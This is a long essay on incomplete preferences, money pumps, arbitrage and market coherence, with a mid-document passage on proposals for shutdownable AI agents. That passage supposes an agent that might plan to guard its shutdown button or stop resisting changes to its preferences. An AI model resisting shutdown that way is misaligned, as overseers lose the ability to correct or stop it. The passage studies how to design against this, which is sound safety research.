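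Without uncertainty, even an agent that looks only one step ahead is unexploitable if it follows the first part of the rule. An agent that plans ahead and follows the whole rule is also opportunistic. This remains true under uncertainty, as long as an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. Petersen removes this condition for agents that reason backwards from the end of the problem. Instead of transitivity, he assumes only that no cycle of "at least as preferred" contains a strict preference.

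So a single agent can avoid dominated strategies without complete preferences, unless the rule or this notion of dominance is flawed, and critics have attacked both.

### Offers that may never come

Wentworth objects that the Caprice Rule requires an agent to know which trades will be available. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later. He thinks the small decision problems in these examples leave out most of the trades that could happen in a larger world.

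Thornley replies that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a gamble. Suppose the diner's two rankings are John's and David's utilities, which are 2 and 1 for mushroom. If swapping to anchovy brings a one-in-four chance of pepperoni, the swap has expected utilities of 1.5 and 2.75. Keeping the mushroom is better on the first ranking and swapping is better on the second, so under the rule the diner may do either. If the chance of pepperoni is above one-half, swapping is better on both rankings, and the diner must swap.

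Another commenter thought keeping the mushroom is a mistake even at one in four. If the offer comes, swapping gives the diner pepperoni, which is better than mushroom. If it doesn't, swapping gives them anchovy, which is no worse. This argument relies on a definition where one gamble dominates another if it is sometimes better and never worse, and an unranked result counts as "never worse".

Thornley answered that this definition leads to cycles. His example of a preference gap is between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, where a dollar either way makes no difference. Suppose we toss a coin. By the commenter's definition:

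1. The album dominates a gamble that gives the album minus a dollar on heads and the egg plus a dollar on tails.
2. That gamble dominates the egg.
3. The egg dominates a gamble that gives the egg minus a dollar on heads and the album plus a dollar on tails.
4. That second gamble dominates the album.

In each comparison, one side of the coin brings a result that is a dollar better and the other brings an unranked result. The same coin settles all four comparisons, although the commenter suspected that Thornley's cycle works only by changing the circumstances from one comparison to the next. The cycle is a good reason to reject the definition. Thornley accepts a narrower principle, that a gamble is better if its result is at least as preferred in every case and strictly preferred in some. An unranked result doesn't meet that condition, so the diner may keep the mushroom.

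Uncertainty does make incomplete preferences awkward in other ways. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that, when there are enough options, incomplete preferences can't satisfy both the independence axiom and Negative Dominance, which requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another also prefer some outcome of the first to some outcome of the second.

In a constructed example, one ranking gives apples 2 points and oranges 1, and the other does the reverse. Gaining three apples and losing two oranges scores +4 on the first ranking and −1 on the second. Losing two apples and gaining three oranges scores −1 and +4. Neither trade is better than doing nothing on both rankings, but a coin toss between them has an expected score of +1.5 on each. An agent that goes by expected scores therefore prefers the toss to doing nothing, although it doesn't prefer either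 trade to doing nothing.

Soares's million-dollar offers have the same structure. Alice and Bob both wanted the gamble beforehand, but either outcome would leave one of them a dollar poorer. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, asks whether another puzzle about choice under uncertainty shows that rational preferences must be complete, and develops a new theory of incomplete preferences. These cases raise difficulties for a theory of incomplete preferences, but none of them involves a sure loss.

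### Whether the rule completes preferences as it goes

Wentworth also suspects that the Caprice Rule fills in an agent's preferences one decision at a time. Once the diner has given up pepperoni for anchovy, they must refuse mushroom, just as they would if they preferred anchovy to mushroom. Petersen calls this kind of narrowing "trammelling".

Petersen argues that an agent isn't trammelled if it foresees its choices. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will get there, but the mule hasn't acquired a preference for hay. It is carrying out a plan it chose arbitrarily. He acknowledges that this part of his case is a conceptual argument, not a theorem.

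Unforeseen choices can narrow an agent's options. Suppose the diner gives up pepperoni for anchovy, expecting no further offers, and then somebody offers mushroom. The diner has to refuse, although they had no plan for this offer. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into classes such that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes, it can always choose freely among the best options of each class. For example, someone who can't compare pizzas with concerts may have to rule out a second-rate pizza, but will never have to rule out the best pizza or the best concert.

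The limit doesn't apply to markets because it depends on the assumption that if X is comparable with Y, and Y with Z, then X is comparable with Z. This assumption fails for John and David's full menu. They both prefer sausage to anchovy and to mushroom, but as a pair they can't compare anchovy with mushroom. It also fails in markets, where two allocations may not be comparable with each other, but both are comparable with a third in which everybody has more of everything than in either.

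In the discussion of Petersen's essay, Wentworth replied that choosing a plan at the outset only moves the trammelling to the start, since the agent then behaves as if its preferences were complete. A mathematical result supports this. If the agent can randomize between plans, every undominated plan maximizes some weighted sum of the agent's rankings, so someone who watches the agent carry out a single plan can always find a utility function that fits what it does.

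Petersen answered that an agent that picks anchovy over pepperoni today may pick pepperoni if it faces the same choice again. We would make false predictions if we took its first choice to show a preference. This seems right, and it limits what Wentworth's point can establish, because a utility function that we can find only after the agent has chosen is much less than the coherence arguments were supposed to establish.

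Thornley admits a different weakness, which is that an agent may have no reason to keep the gaps in its preferences. An agent that prefers one option to another has a reason to keep that preference, because losing it would lead to worse choices by its current standards. But if an agent with a gap between two options came to prefer one of them, it would choose that one, and it has no objection to that now. So even if nothing forces the agent to close its gaps, it may not resist a change that closes them.

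The dispute matters to these writers because of a proposal for AI systems that don't resist being shut down. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025, last revised July 2026) suggests training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. Such an agent has a preference gap between an early shutdown and a late one. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, it maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely it is to be shut down at each point, so it has no reason to spend resources on preventing or causing a shutdown. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues 2024) describes a reward function meant to train agents to pursue their goals well within each length of time and to choose randomly between lengths. If competent agents had to close their preference gaps, the proposal would fail.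 Wentworth worries that an agent that chose its plan at the outset might plan to guard the shutdown button. Petersen agrees that his own rule wouldn't prevent this by itself, and says that Thornley's further conditions must do so.

### Gustafsson's and Mandler's positions

Gustafsson objected to Thornley's solution in the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*. At the second step of the souring pump, the diner holds anchovy and can have mushroom. Pepperoni is no longer available, so Gustafsson sees no reason for the diner to let it affect the choice. He defends decision-tree separability, the principle that a rational choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this principle, and Gustafsson classes the rule with "resolute choice", the policy of making a plan and sticking to it.

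Resolute choice can protect even an agent with cyclic preferences from money pumps, but at some point the agent has to pick an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley points out that his rule never requires this, since it only breaks ties between unranked options. Gustafsson had already considered a version of resolute choice with that feature in his book, and he rejects it for the same reason as the other versions. He adds that a wish to avoid money pumps can't justify the rule, because completing one's preferences would also avoid them.

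Thornley's main answer is that Gustafsson is asking what rationality requires, whereas Thornley is asking what advanced artificial agents will do. If an agent can avoid waste by remembering what it turned down, we can't infer from its avoiding waste that its preferences are complete, whether or not this method is rational. Thornley has the stronger argument if the aim is to describe a system by its behavior.

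The economist Michael Mandler thinks that much of the trouble comes from using "preference" in two senses. If it means whatever a person chooses, preferences are complete, because a person who has to choose will choose something, but they may not be transitive. Someone might choose law over music on Monday and music over a better-paid legal career on Tuesday. If preference means a judgment about what is better for the person, it's reasonable to expect transitivity, but the person may have no judgment about some pairs. Mandler concludes that rationality implies completeness or transitivity, but not both.

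*Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) lists Mandler with Robert Aumann, Truman Bewley and Leonard Savage among those who deny that rationality requires completeness. It mentions the usual defense of completeness, that "people, in the end, make choices". On Mandler's account, this defense succeeds for only one of the two senses of preference, the one in which transitivity is doubtful.

His distinction also applies to markets. A market always responds to an offer, even if only by refusing it. But a refusal alone doesn't show that the market prefers what it has, because it might also have refused the reverse trade.

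### Why a market may lack this way out

The Caprice Rule concerns one agent with several rankings. When Wentworth described such an agent as a set of subagents who could trade with each other, Petersen replied that building a group out of several agents isn't the same as building one agent with incomplete preferences. Neither Petersen nor Thornley applies the rules to markets, but we can infer from each trader's veto that a market may be unable to follow the Caprice Rule.

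Ada and Ben earlier blocked two offers. In the first, Ada would have given up a sack of grain so that Ben could gain two. In the second, Ben would have given up a sack so that Ada could gain two.

| Offers accepted | Ada's utility | Ben's utility | Caprice Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 256 | 256 | Excludes it |
| Only the first | 196 | 384 | Permits it |
| Only the second | 400 | 192 | Permits it |
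| Both | 324 | 320 | Permits it |

A single agent with these two rankings can accept the first offer and decide about the second when it comes. Either way, its result is undominated. It may end up worse off on one of its rankings, but no separate person holds that ranking and can refuse the offer.

In a market, the first ranking belongs to Ada. If she accepts the first offer, she falls to 196 and Ben rises to 384. Ben would then veto the second offer, because it would take him down to 320. Ada can foresee this, which gives her another reason to veto the first offer. They end up with 256 each, the one result that the Caprice Rule excludes. In vetoing the second offer, Ben would be reasoning just as Gustafsson recommends, by considering only what he can still get.

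As in Soares's examples, a binding promise from Ben or a payment to Ada would solve the problem. So a market can do as well as a single agent here, but only with contracts or payments, whereas the agent needs only a rule. When neither contracts nor payments are available, a single agent's ability to avoid dominated strategies without completing its preferences doesn't help the market.

### What the absence of arbitrage determines

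Finance has an exact theory of what follows from avoiding sure losses. An arbitrage is a set of trades that costs nothing, can't lose money and might make some. In 1979 Michael Harrison and David Kreps connected the absence of arbitrage to the existence of what is now usually called a pricing measure. A pricing measure gives each possible outcome a positive weight, and the weights add up to 1. When interest is zero, the price of every traded asset is its weighted average payoff. If there is no arbitrage, at least one pricing measure fits the prices, and in complete markets exactly one does.

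Suppose the interest rate is zero and a stock that costs $100 today will be worth $120, $100 or $80 tomorrow. For the weighted average of tomorrow's values to be $100, the weights on $120 and $80 must be equal. If each weight is *q*, the weight on $100 is 1 − 2*q*. Any *q* between 0 and ½ works, so there are infinitely many pricing measures.

A call option struck at $100 gives its owner the right to buy the stock tomorrow for $100. It is worth $20 if the stock rises and nothing otherwise, so its price should be 20*q*, which can be anything between $0 and $10. At a price of zero, anyone could pick up a free chance of $20. At $10, a trader could sell the call, borrow $40 and buy half a share for $50:

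| Stock price tomorrow | Value of half a share | Owed on the call | Loan repayment | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $60 | $20 | $40 | $0 |
| $100 | $50 | $0 | $40 | $10 |
| $80 | $40 | $0 | $40 | $0 |

This costs nothing and can't lose money, so $10 is too high. At any price strictly between the limits, there is no arbitrage.

Similarly, acyclic preferences over finitely many options always agree with at least one complete ranking, and with exactly one if they are already complete. An investor who accepted only trades that are good under every pricing measure would neither buy nor sell the call at $3. The investor would still do neither at $3.10, and so has a preference gap by the small-improvement test.

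If the call starts trading at $6, *q* must be 0.3, and the gap closes. A contract that pays $1 if the stock stays at $100 must then cost 40 cents, and the price of every other bet on tomorrow's stock price follows. A new contract can therefore complete a market, as we would expect from Wentworth and Lorell's argument. But the absence of arbitrage doesn't explain why the call trades at $6 instead of $2. That depends on the traders' beliefs, wealth and attitudes to risk.

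Even a unique pricing measure is not a utility function for the market. Its weights needn't match anyone's beliefs, because an outcome in which people badly need money can have a high weight without being likely. It also gives the value only of trades too small to change today's prices.

### Arbitrage against a group

Robert Nau and Kevin McCardle extended the test to groups in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium* (1991). They imagine an outside observer who knows which trades each member of a group would accept. If the observer can combine some of these trades into a riskless profit, the group fails the test, even if each member is consistent. In their theory, a market that passes is in competitive equilibrium.

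Ada and Ben fail this test before their first swap. Each has six sacks and six jars and a utility of 216. A middleman can buy a sack from Ben for 0.6 jars and sell it to Ada for 1.5 jars. Ben's utility rises to about 218, Ada's rises to about 220, and the middleman keeps 0.9 jars.

Whether this is exploitation depends on what we compare it with. Ada and Ben could have traded directly and kept the 0.9 jars, but both are better off than before the middleman came. They have suffered no sure loss, so they were inexploitable, and the middleman's profit is a share of a gain they had been passing up. Calling that profit exploitation makes the test much more demanding, because an inexploitable market must then have no gains from trade left that a middleman could profit from arranging.

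Even a market that passes this stricter test may not have a utility function. After their swap, Ada and Ben both value a little extra grain at one jar per sack, so a middleman can no longer profit from them. They still veto the outsider's two separate offers. No middleman would make those offers for profit, because making both would mean giving away two sacks of grain.

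## Whether real markets avoid sure losses and take sure gains

If a market is a unanimity committee, it should avoid sure losses. If it also tends towards having a utility function, its traders must take the sure gains open to them. Economists have looked for sure losses in inconsistent prices, and for untaken gains in how people share risks.

### The price of Palm

In March 2000, 3Com, a profitable seller of computer networks, sold a small part of Palm, its subsidiary that made hand-held computers. It kept 95% of Palm's shares and announced that it would give them to its shareholders before the end of the year, at 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Since no share can be worth less than zero, a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share.

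After the first day of trading, Palm closed at $95.06 and 3Com at $81.81. Lamont and Thaler (2003), in *Can the Market Add and Subtract?*, work out what these prices implied about the rest of 3Com:

81.81 − 1.525 × 95.06 = −$63.16 per share.

That comes to about −$22 billion for the whole company, although 3Com had more than $10 a share in cash and securities alone.

On paper, anyone could profit from this. A trader could borrow 1,525 Palm shares, sell them for about $145,000, buy 1,000 3Com shares for about $82,000, and keep the $63,000 difference. When 3Com handed out its Palm shares, the trader would return them to the lender and still own the 3Com shares. Newspapers explained the error the next day, but it lasted for 47 trading days.

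Lamont and Thaler blame the pricing error on the difficulty of borrowing Palm shares. There is no central market for borrowing shares, so a trader has to find an owner willing to lend, and individual investors rarely lend. Lending grew slowly, and in the first month traders had borrowed and sold only 19% of the shares 3Com had sold to the public. The figure rose to 45% in the second month and 148% in July. It could exceed 100% because traders could borrow the same share more than once. The error shrank as traders sold more borrowed shares.

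Option prices show how costly the obstacle was. A trader could imitate the sale of a borrowed share by combining options with a loan. On March 17 a Palm share cost $55.25, but an imitation sale lasting until November brought in only $39.12, or 29% less. When Lamont and Thaler valued Palm using options with closer to six months left, the rest of 3Com was worth $1.56 a share, compared with −$16.26 at actual share prices. So the prices were wrong, but traders could make little money from them after costs. Lamont did profit from a few remaining gaps, though he and Thaler suspect that larger trades would have closed them.

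Among 18 sales like Palm's between 1996 and 2000, Lamont and Thaler found six in which share prices clearly implied a negative value for the rest of the parent company. All six subsidiaries were technology companies.

### Who lost money on Palm

Suppose a trader managed to borrow Palm shares, sold them, and bought 3Com shares. The person who sold the 3Com shares may have expected Palm to end up worth $30 a share, and the person who bought the Palm shares may have expected $120, in which case both were happy with their trades. But whatever Palm turned out to be worth, the two of them together lost at least $63.16 to the trader for each 3Com share.

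A market can therefore suffer a sure loss even if every member approves every trade. Traders veto only the trades they expect to be bad for them, and when their forecasts conflict, they may all expect to gain from a set of trades that is certain to lose the group money. The unanimity rule prevents sure losses for Ada and Ben because they know exactly what they are getting.

People who bought Palm shares directly also made a mistake that a difference of opinion can't explain. An optimist about Palm could have bought its shares through 3Com for less than $54 each and owned part of 3Com as well. Lamont and Thaler point out that lending fees don't explain this, because someone always has to own the shares without lending them. At the peak, such owners held $2.5 billion worth of Palm. Many may have planned to sell within days to someone even more optimistic, since 19% of the tradable shares changed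 hands on an average day.

### Arbitrageurs who run out of money

Even traders who can take both sides of a mispricing may be unable to correct it. In *The Limits of Arbitrage*, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) imagine two identical contracts to deliver German government bonds, priced at DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. An arbitrageur buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and puts down deposits of DM6,500. If the prices converge, the arbitrageur makes DM5,000. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to DM250,000, the arbitrageur has to pay DM5,000 immediately, or close the position at a loss if they can't find the money.

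Most arbitrageurs also invest other people's money. Their clients don't understand the trades in detail, so they judge an arbitrageur by results. After a loss, clients may reasonably suspect incompetence and withdraw their money, just when the gap between the prices is widest and the trade is most promising.

Shleifer and Vishny build this into a model with one unit of an asset whose price is *V* − *S* + *F*. Here *V* is what the asset will eventually be worth, *S* is how much other traders' pessimism lowers the price, and *F* is what arbitrageurs invest. In a constructed example, *V* is 100, *S* is 20 and *F* is 10, so the price is 90. Deeper pessimism then raises *S* to 30. If arbitrageurs still had 10 to invest, the price would be 80. But if their clients withdraw enough money to double every loss, so that a fund whose investments fall by 10% shrinks by 20%, the price falls to about 77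 and the arbitrageurs have only about 7 left. Buying the asset now will return about 30%, compared with 11% at the earlier price, but the arbitrageurs can buy less of it than before.

In this example, the losers are the pessimists who sell for 77 and the clients who withdraw when the price is lowest. Because managers fear such withdrawals, they are cautious from the start and may leave a large pricing error alone even when they are certain it will eventually disappear.

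### Contradictory prices on Polymarket

Prediction markets are a good place to look for sure losses because we know exactly what their contracts will pay in each outcome. On Polymarket, the platform in most of this research, a "Yes" contract pays $1 if an event happens and a "No" contract pays $1 if it doesn't. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Ghafouri, Kiffer and colleagues, 2025) examines markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. It looks for three kinds of contradiction and estimates how much traders made from each.

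| Contradiction | Constructed example | Estimated profit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes and No on one question don't add up to $1 | Yes costs 45 cents and No costs 50 cents | $10.6 million |
| The Yes prices for all outcomes of one event don't add up to $1 | Three candidates cost 30, 30 and 37 cents | $29.0 million |
| Prices in two related markets conflict | "The Democrat wins" costs less than all the Democrat's possible winning margins together | $95,000 |

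The third kind was the hardest to find. Saguillo and colleagues had a language model compare more than 46,000 pairs of election markets, then checked the most likely pairs by hand. Only 13 met their definition. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million in all. The most successful account made $2 million in about 4,000 transactions, and the top ten accounts made about a fifth of the total.

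One account bought both Yes and No on the same question for less than two cents each and made $58,983. One of the two contracts had to pay $1, so someone sold the winning contract for less than two cents.

However, much of the $39.6 million may not have been riskless. Saguillo and colleagues treated everything an account bought within about an hour as one arbitrage attempt. Someone who bought Yes at 40 cents and then, after some news, bought No at 50 cents would count as an arbitrageur, even though the first purchase was an ordinary bet. They also counted trades that left out unlikely outcomes, and estimated what the missing contracts would have cost.

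*Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) used much stricter rules, counting a profit only if a trader bought a complete set of contracts within ten minutes, or converted contracts with Polymarket's tool within about ten seconds of buying them. It found $291,424 in profits for the same twelve months, about a hundredth of the earlier estimate for events with several outcomes.

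They left out mismatches between Yes and No on a single question because Polymarket treats an offer to buy Yes at 40 cents as an offer to sell No at 60. In a week of data with more than 308 million messages, the two lists of offers matched except for 20 isolated inconsistencies, which Gebele and colleagues attribute to the data feed. The first kind of contradiction may therefore be very rare at any single moment.

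### Why some contradictions last

Suppose Yes contracts on three candidates cost 97 cents together. Exactly one candidate will win, so the set will pay $1, but only after the election. If that is a year away, a trader might do as well with a savings account. Suppose instead that the three No contracts cost $1.97 together. Exactly two candidates will lose, so this set is worth $2, and Polymarket's conversion tool lets the trader collect that amount immediately. The profit is three cents in both cases, but in the second the trader can use the same money again within seconds.

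Polymarket offers no such conversion for Yes contracts. In a sample from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes in which Yes contracts were too cheap in this sense, and only 36 in which No contracts were. Under Polymarket's earlier trading system, which had no conversion tool, the two errors were about equally common. The two systems also differed in other ways, but the imbalance is good evidence that errors last longer when correcting them ties up money.

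Of the 624 episodes in the duration analysis, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. The median length was 16 seconds among the YES errors that could be timed exactly. Traders evidently correct some errors quickly and are content to leave others. Competition also seems to be reducing the rewards, since the median profit from a conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to about eight cents in early 2026.

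A person who sells part of a three-candidate set too cheaply doesn't necessarily take a sure loss by their own standards, because they may prefer 97 cents today to a dollar next year. Selling a two-cent contract on both sides of a question would be harder to defend.

Markets that are each consistent can also contradict each other. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, compared more than 100,000 events on ten platforms and found that about 6% appeared on more than one. Prices for the same event differed by 2–4% on average after allowing for trading costs. A trader who buys Yes on one platform and No on another can't cancel the two positions against each other, and has to leave money on both until the event is over.

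Two platforms can price similar bets differently without contradiction if the bets settle on different data. Kalshi settles bets on New York's highest temperature with readings from Central Park, whereas Polymarket has used LaGuardia Airport, so their contracts can pay different amounts. When the contracts are the same but the prices differ, whether "the market" contradicts itself depends on whether we count the platforms as one market or two.

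### How to test for missing insurance

A utility function requires taking sure gains as well as avoiding sure losses. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell challenge economists about missing contracts by asking, "why aren't you rich yet?" Insurance is the obvious place to look for such contracts, because nearly everyone dislikes risk.

Suppose two farmers are equally wealthy, agree about the chances of rain, and have utilities equal to the logarithm of what they consume. In a normal year one of them, at random, harvests 150 sacks and the other 50. If they insure each other, both consume 100. In a drought that cuts the total to 160, both consume 80. The insurance protects each farmer against having the worse harvest, but not against a fall in the total.

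The general rule follows from the fixed weights of an efficient equilibrium. If person *i* has weight *wᵢ*, maximizing the weighted sum of logarithms makes *wᵢ*/*cᵢ* the same for everyone, where *cᵢ* is consumption. When the weights add up to 1, each person therefore consumes *wᵢ* × *C*, where *C* is the total. Own income doesn't appear in this formula. Economists test it by estimating *b* in

growth of own consumption = growth of total consumption + *b* × growth of own income.

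With full insurance, *b* is zero. If *b* is above zero, people's shares of consumption change with their luck, so the group isn't maximizing one sum with fixed weights. But people with different beliefs would fail this test even if every possible contract existed, because they would bet against each other. A group can also pass without any market, for example if relatives help each other.

### Indian villages and American wages

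Robert Townsend's *Risk and Insurance in Village India* (1994) applied this test to about ten years of records from three poor farming villages in southern India, where harvests were very uncertain. Household consumption moved with the village average, and after allowing for that average, a household's own income, sickness or unemployment had little effect. Statistical tests still rejected full insurance, and in one village landless people were less protected than their neighbors. Martin Ravallion and Shubham Chaudhuri later reanalyzed data from the same villages and found that a household's own income had a stronger effect on its consumption than Townsend had reported.

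Maurizio Mazzocco and Shiv Saini pointed out in 2012 that the usual test can reject efficient risk sharing merely because some people mind risk less than others and agree to bear more of it. When they allowed for this, they still rejected efficient sharing within Indian villages, but not within castes. This suggests that people had taken most of the gains from sharing risk with those they knew and trusted, but had missed gains from sharing it more widely.

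Orazio Attanasio and Steven Davis studied a much richer economy in *Relative Wage Movements and the Distribution of Consumption* (1996). They grouped American households by education and year of birth, and combined wage data from one survey with spending data from another. During the 1980s, the wages of less educated workers fell behind. With full insurance, their consumption would have kept pace with everyone else's, but lasting changes in relative wages led to large changes in relative consumption. Attanasio and Davis called this a "spectacular failure" of insurance between groups.

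Richard Blundell, Luigi Pistaferri and Ian Preston (2008) separated lasting changes in income from temporary ones. In American data, a lasting 10% fall in a household's after-tax income reduced its spending on nondurable goods by about 6.4%, and a temporary fall of the same size reduced it by about 0.5%. Households can cover a temporary loss from savings, so the small drop in spending doesn't show that they were insured. The 6.4% drop shows that they bore much of the risk of a lasting fall, which is the largest risk to their income.

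In *Propagation and Insurance in Village Networks* (2024), Cynthia Kinnan and colleagues found that when a Thai village household that runs a business suffers a shock, it cuts back production, and the people who work for it or trade with it lose income. Access to insurance reduces this effect. Part of the gain from insuring one household therefore goes to its neighbors, who are not parties to the contract.

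So there is plenty of uninsured risk for Wentworth and Lorell's middleman to remove. It remains unclear why nobody has made a fortune by doing so.

### When traders hide what they know

In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that private information can make some gains from trade impossible to collect. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each privately know how much an item is worth to them. If neither can be sure beforehand that a trade is worthwhile, no procedure can make them trade exactly when the buyer values the item more than the seller does, unless someone forces them to take part or adds money from outside.

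Suppose the cost and the value are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100. An organizer could get honest answers by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Each person's answer would then affect whether they trade but not their price, so neither would have a reason to lie. But if the value is $90 and the cost is $20, the buyer pays $20, the seller receives $90, and the organizer loses $70.

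A middleman who wants to earn money can do the reverse. He can charge the buyer $50 more than the seller's stated cost and pay the seller $50 less than the buyer's stated value, and arrange a trade only if both still want it. In the same case, the buyer pays $70, the seller receives $40, and the middleman keeps $30. But he has to turn away any buyer and seller whose combined gain from trading is less than $50.

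| Procedure | Smallest gain that leads to a trade | Chance of a trade | Average total gain | Middleman's average income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile trade takes place | Anything above $0 | 50% | $16.67 | −$16.67 |
| The best procedure that pays for itself | $25 | 28% | $14.06 | $0 |
| The most profitable procedure for the middleman | $50 | 12.5% | $8.33 | $4.17 |

The total gain is only what the trade creates, before any payments to or from the middleman. Under his best plan, he arranges just a quarter of the worthwhile trades. He may well get rich, but that wouldn't show that the market had taken all its gains.

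*Why Not Subagents?* allows for failure when bargaining breaks down. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that some breakdown is unavoidable here, even if both traders are perfectly rational and use the best available procedure. Wentworth and Lorell could reply that a gain nobody can collect isn't available. But then a market could still have preference gaps after its traders had signed every contract worth signing. It would be stable without being a utility maximizer.

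The theorem matters less in large markets. With many buyers and sellers, one person's false answer has little effect on the price, and the lost gains from trade shrink quickly as more traders join. This fits the nearly perfect efficiency of laboratory auctions. A person's own bad luck is harder to insure, because that person often knows much more than anyone else about how likely it is.

### Gains that nobody can take alone

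John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis proved in 1986 that a market with incomplete insurance usually allocates even its existing assets inefficiently. In almost every economy of the kind they study, with several goods and some risks that people can't insure, a planner could make everyone better off just by changing who holds those assets and then letting people trade freely.

The reason is that what people hold today affects tomorrow's prices, and those prices can help or harm people when they are short of money. In this constructed example, people store peppers instead of holding financial assets. Tomorrow everyone will have ten mushrooms and the four peppers they stored today. A random half will also harvest twelve peppers, while the others' crops fail. Nobody can buy crop insurance, and everyone's utility is ln *p* + ln *m*.

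The price will be one mushroom per pepper. The lucky half will have goods worth 26 mushrooms and will sell peppers to the unlucky half, who will have goods worth 14. If everyone had stored slightly more, peppers would be cheaper, so the lucky would lose some income and the unlucky would save money when they needed it most. Everyone would welcome this before knowing whose crops will fail.

But one person's peppers don't change the price, so nobody has a reason to store more in order to change it. If one person stores more at the given price, their expected utility rises at a rate of 0.110 per extra pepper. If everyone stores more, each person's expected utility rises at a rate of 0.120 per extra pepper they store. People will stop when the cost of storing another pepper reaches 0.110, so they would all be better off if everyone stored slightly more.

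This is a difficult case for a middleman. Two traders who sign a contract to store more would bear the whole cost and receive almost none of the benefit from lower prices. So the contract has to cover a large part of the market, but each person would prefer to stay out while the others sign. Crop insurance would solve the problem more directly, but the middleman would again have to find out whose crops are likely to fail.

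### The contract somebody should have sold

Private information doesn't fully explain the lack of insurance. The wage changes that Attanasio and Davis studied affected whole groups of workers, and the statistics were public. No individual could have faked a fall in the average wage of people who left school in the same year, so insurance against it should have been much easier to write than insurance against losing one's own job.

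Timing is one possible obstacle. Workers would have to sign before anyone knew which group would do well, perhaps while they were still children. Once the gap had opened, the winners would have no more reason to share than Carol had after taking the whole shipment of peppers. It would also be hard to make the winners pay over several decades, because people can't pledge their future labor as they can pledge a house.

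The economist Robert Shiller spent years promoting markets in large risks of this kind, including changes in national income and house prices. In 2006 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange introduced futures contracts on house prices in American cities, using indexes he had helped develop. Homeowners could use the contracts to insure against a fall in local prices, but few people traded them, even though the size of the risk soon became clear in the housing crash.

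Wentworth and Lorell expected most of the work to be designing contracts whose benefits are obvious to laypeople, and marketing them. Shiller's experience supports that part of their answer. But if explaining and selling a contract costs more than a middleman can charge for it, people can keep missing the gain without anyone having an easy way to get rich by offering it.

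## How the verdict depends on the description and the test of agency

People go without insurance that would benefit them, but whether "the market" therefore chose badly depends on what it was choosing between. Soares replied to Wentworth that a market chooses between allocations, not totals. If he is right, a market may look incoherent only because we have described its outcomes too coarsely.

### One market under three descriptions

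Alice and Bob's combined purchases violated the weak axiom of revealed preference when Alice's share of their wealth rose from 10% to 90%. No utility function over totals fits both purchases, but the allocations behind those totals don't conflict:

| | Alice holds | Bob holds |
|---|---|---|
| First occasion | 3 peppers, 1.2 mushrooms | 13.5 peppers, 21.6 mushrooms |
| Second occasion | 21.6 peppers, 13.5 mushrooms | 1.2 peppers, 3 mushrooms |

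Alice prefers the second allocation and Bob prefers the first. Each would block a switch to the one the other prefers, so the market's preferences over allocations have a gap but no contradiction. Both times, the market also maximized a weighted sum of the traders' logarithmic utilities, with 10% of the weight on Alice's utility the first time and 90% the second time.

The better-fitting descriptions are less useful for prediction. Suppose we want to predict what fraction of their money Alice and Bob will spend on peppers. If Alice's weight is *a*, the weighted sum gives (1 + *a*)/3. Fixing *a* at 10% predicts 36.7% every time, which was right on the first occasion, but on the second they spent 63.3%. The fixed sum also implies that Alice should hand most of her new wealth back to Bob, which she won't do. If we choose new weights on each occasion, we can fit both figures, but we could also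 have fitted anything from 33.3% to 66.7%. Using Alice's measured share of the wealth as her weight does work, but then the prediction comes from what we know about each trader, and the market's utility function adds nothing to it.

The description in terms of allocations and vetoes correctly predicts that Alice will keep what she has. But to predict the answer to a large offer, we need to know who owns the goods, and even then we can't tell how the traders will divide a gain. Soares is right that describing outcomes in more detail removes the contradiction, partly because the market then rarely faces the same choice twice, so its choices have fewer chances to conflict.

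Risk causes a further problem for fixed weights. The online essay *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* points out that an economy violates the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) independence axiom, an idea it credits to Scott Garrabrant. In a constructed example, Alice and Bob are equally wealthy and together spend half their money on peppers. Then a drought becomes possible, and Alice, who fears it more, pays Bob 40% of her wealth for insurance. If the drought never comes, she has 30% of the wealth, and together they spend 43% on peppers. So even if no drought comes, what the market buys depends on whether one was possible.

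The same essay suggests that economies may still be stable optimizers of a different kind, since they get better at optimizing over time. It calls them only a possible example because its author knows of no mathematics for how an economy protects itself from armies, thieves and rent-seekers. The author also knows of none for how a utility maximizer keeps its parts from acquiring other goals.

### Whether anything can count as a maximizer

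At the extreme, we can describe outcomes as whole histories and assign a utility of 1 to every history in which a system always behaves as it actually does, and 0 to all others. Every system, including a falling stone, maximizes a utility function defined this way. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) notes that any measure of how far a system pursues goals needs some way to avoid this trivial result.

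Less extreme redescriptions can also hide a real failing. The dean's candidate went round a cycle of contracts, but if we include the total paid, the candidate passes through four states:

A with nothing paid → C with $20 paid → B with $40 paid → A with $60 paid.

No state repeats, so these swaps contain no cycle, and a utility function that rises at every step fits them all. We get the cycle back only if we add that the candidate prefers A and the $60 to A alone. So a money pump reveals a failing only if we already know that the agent values money.

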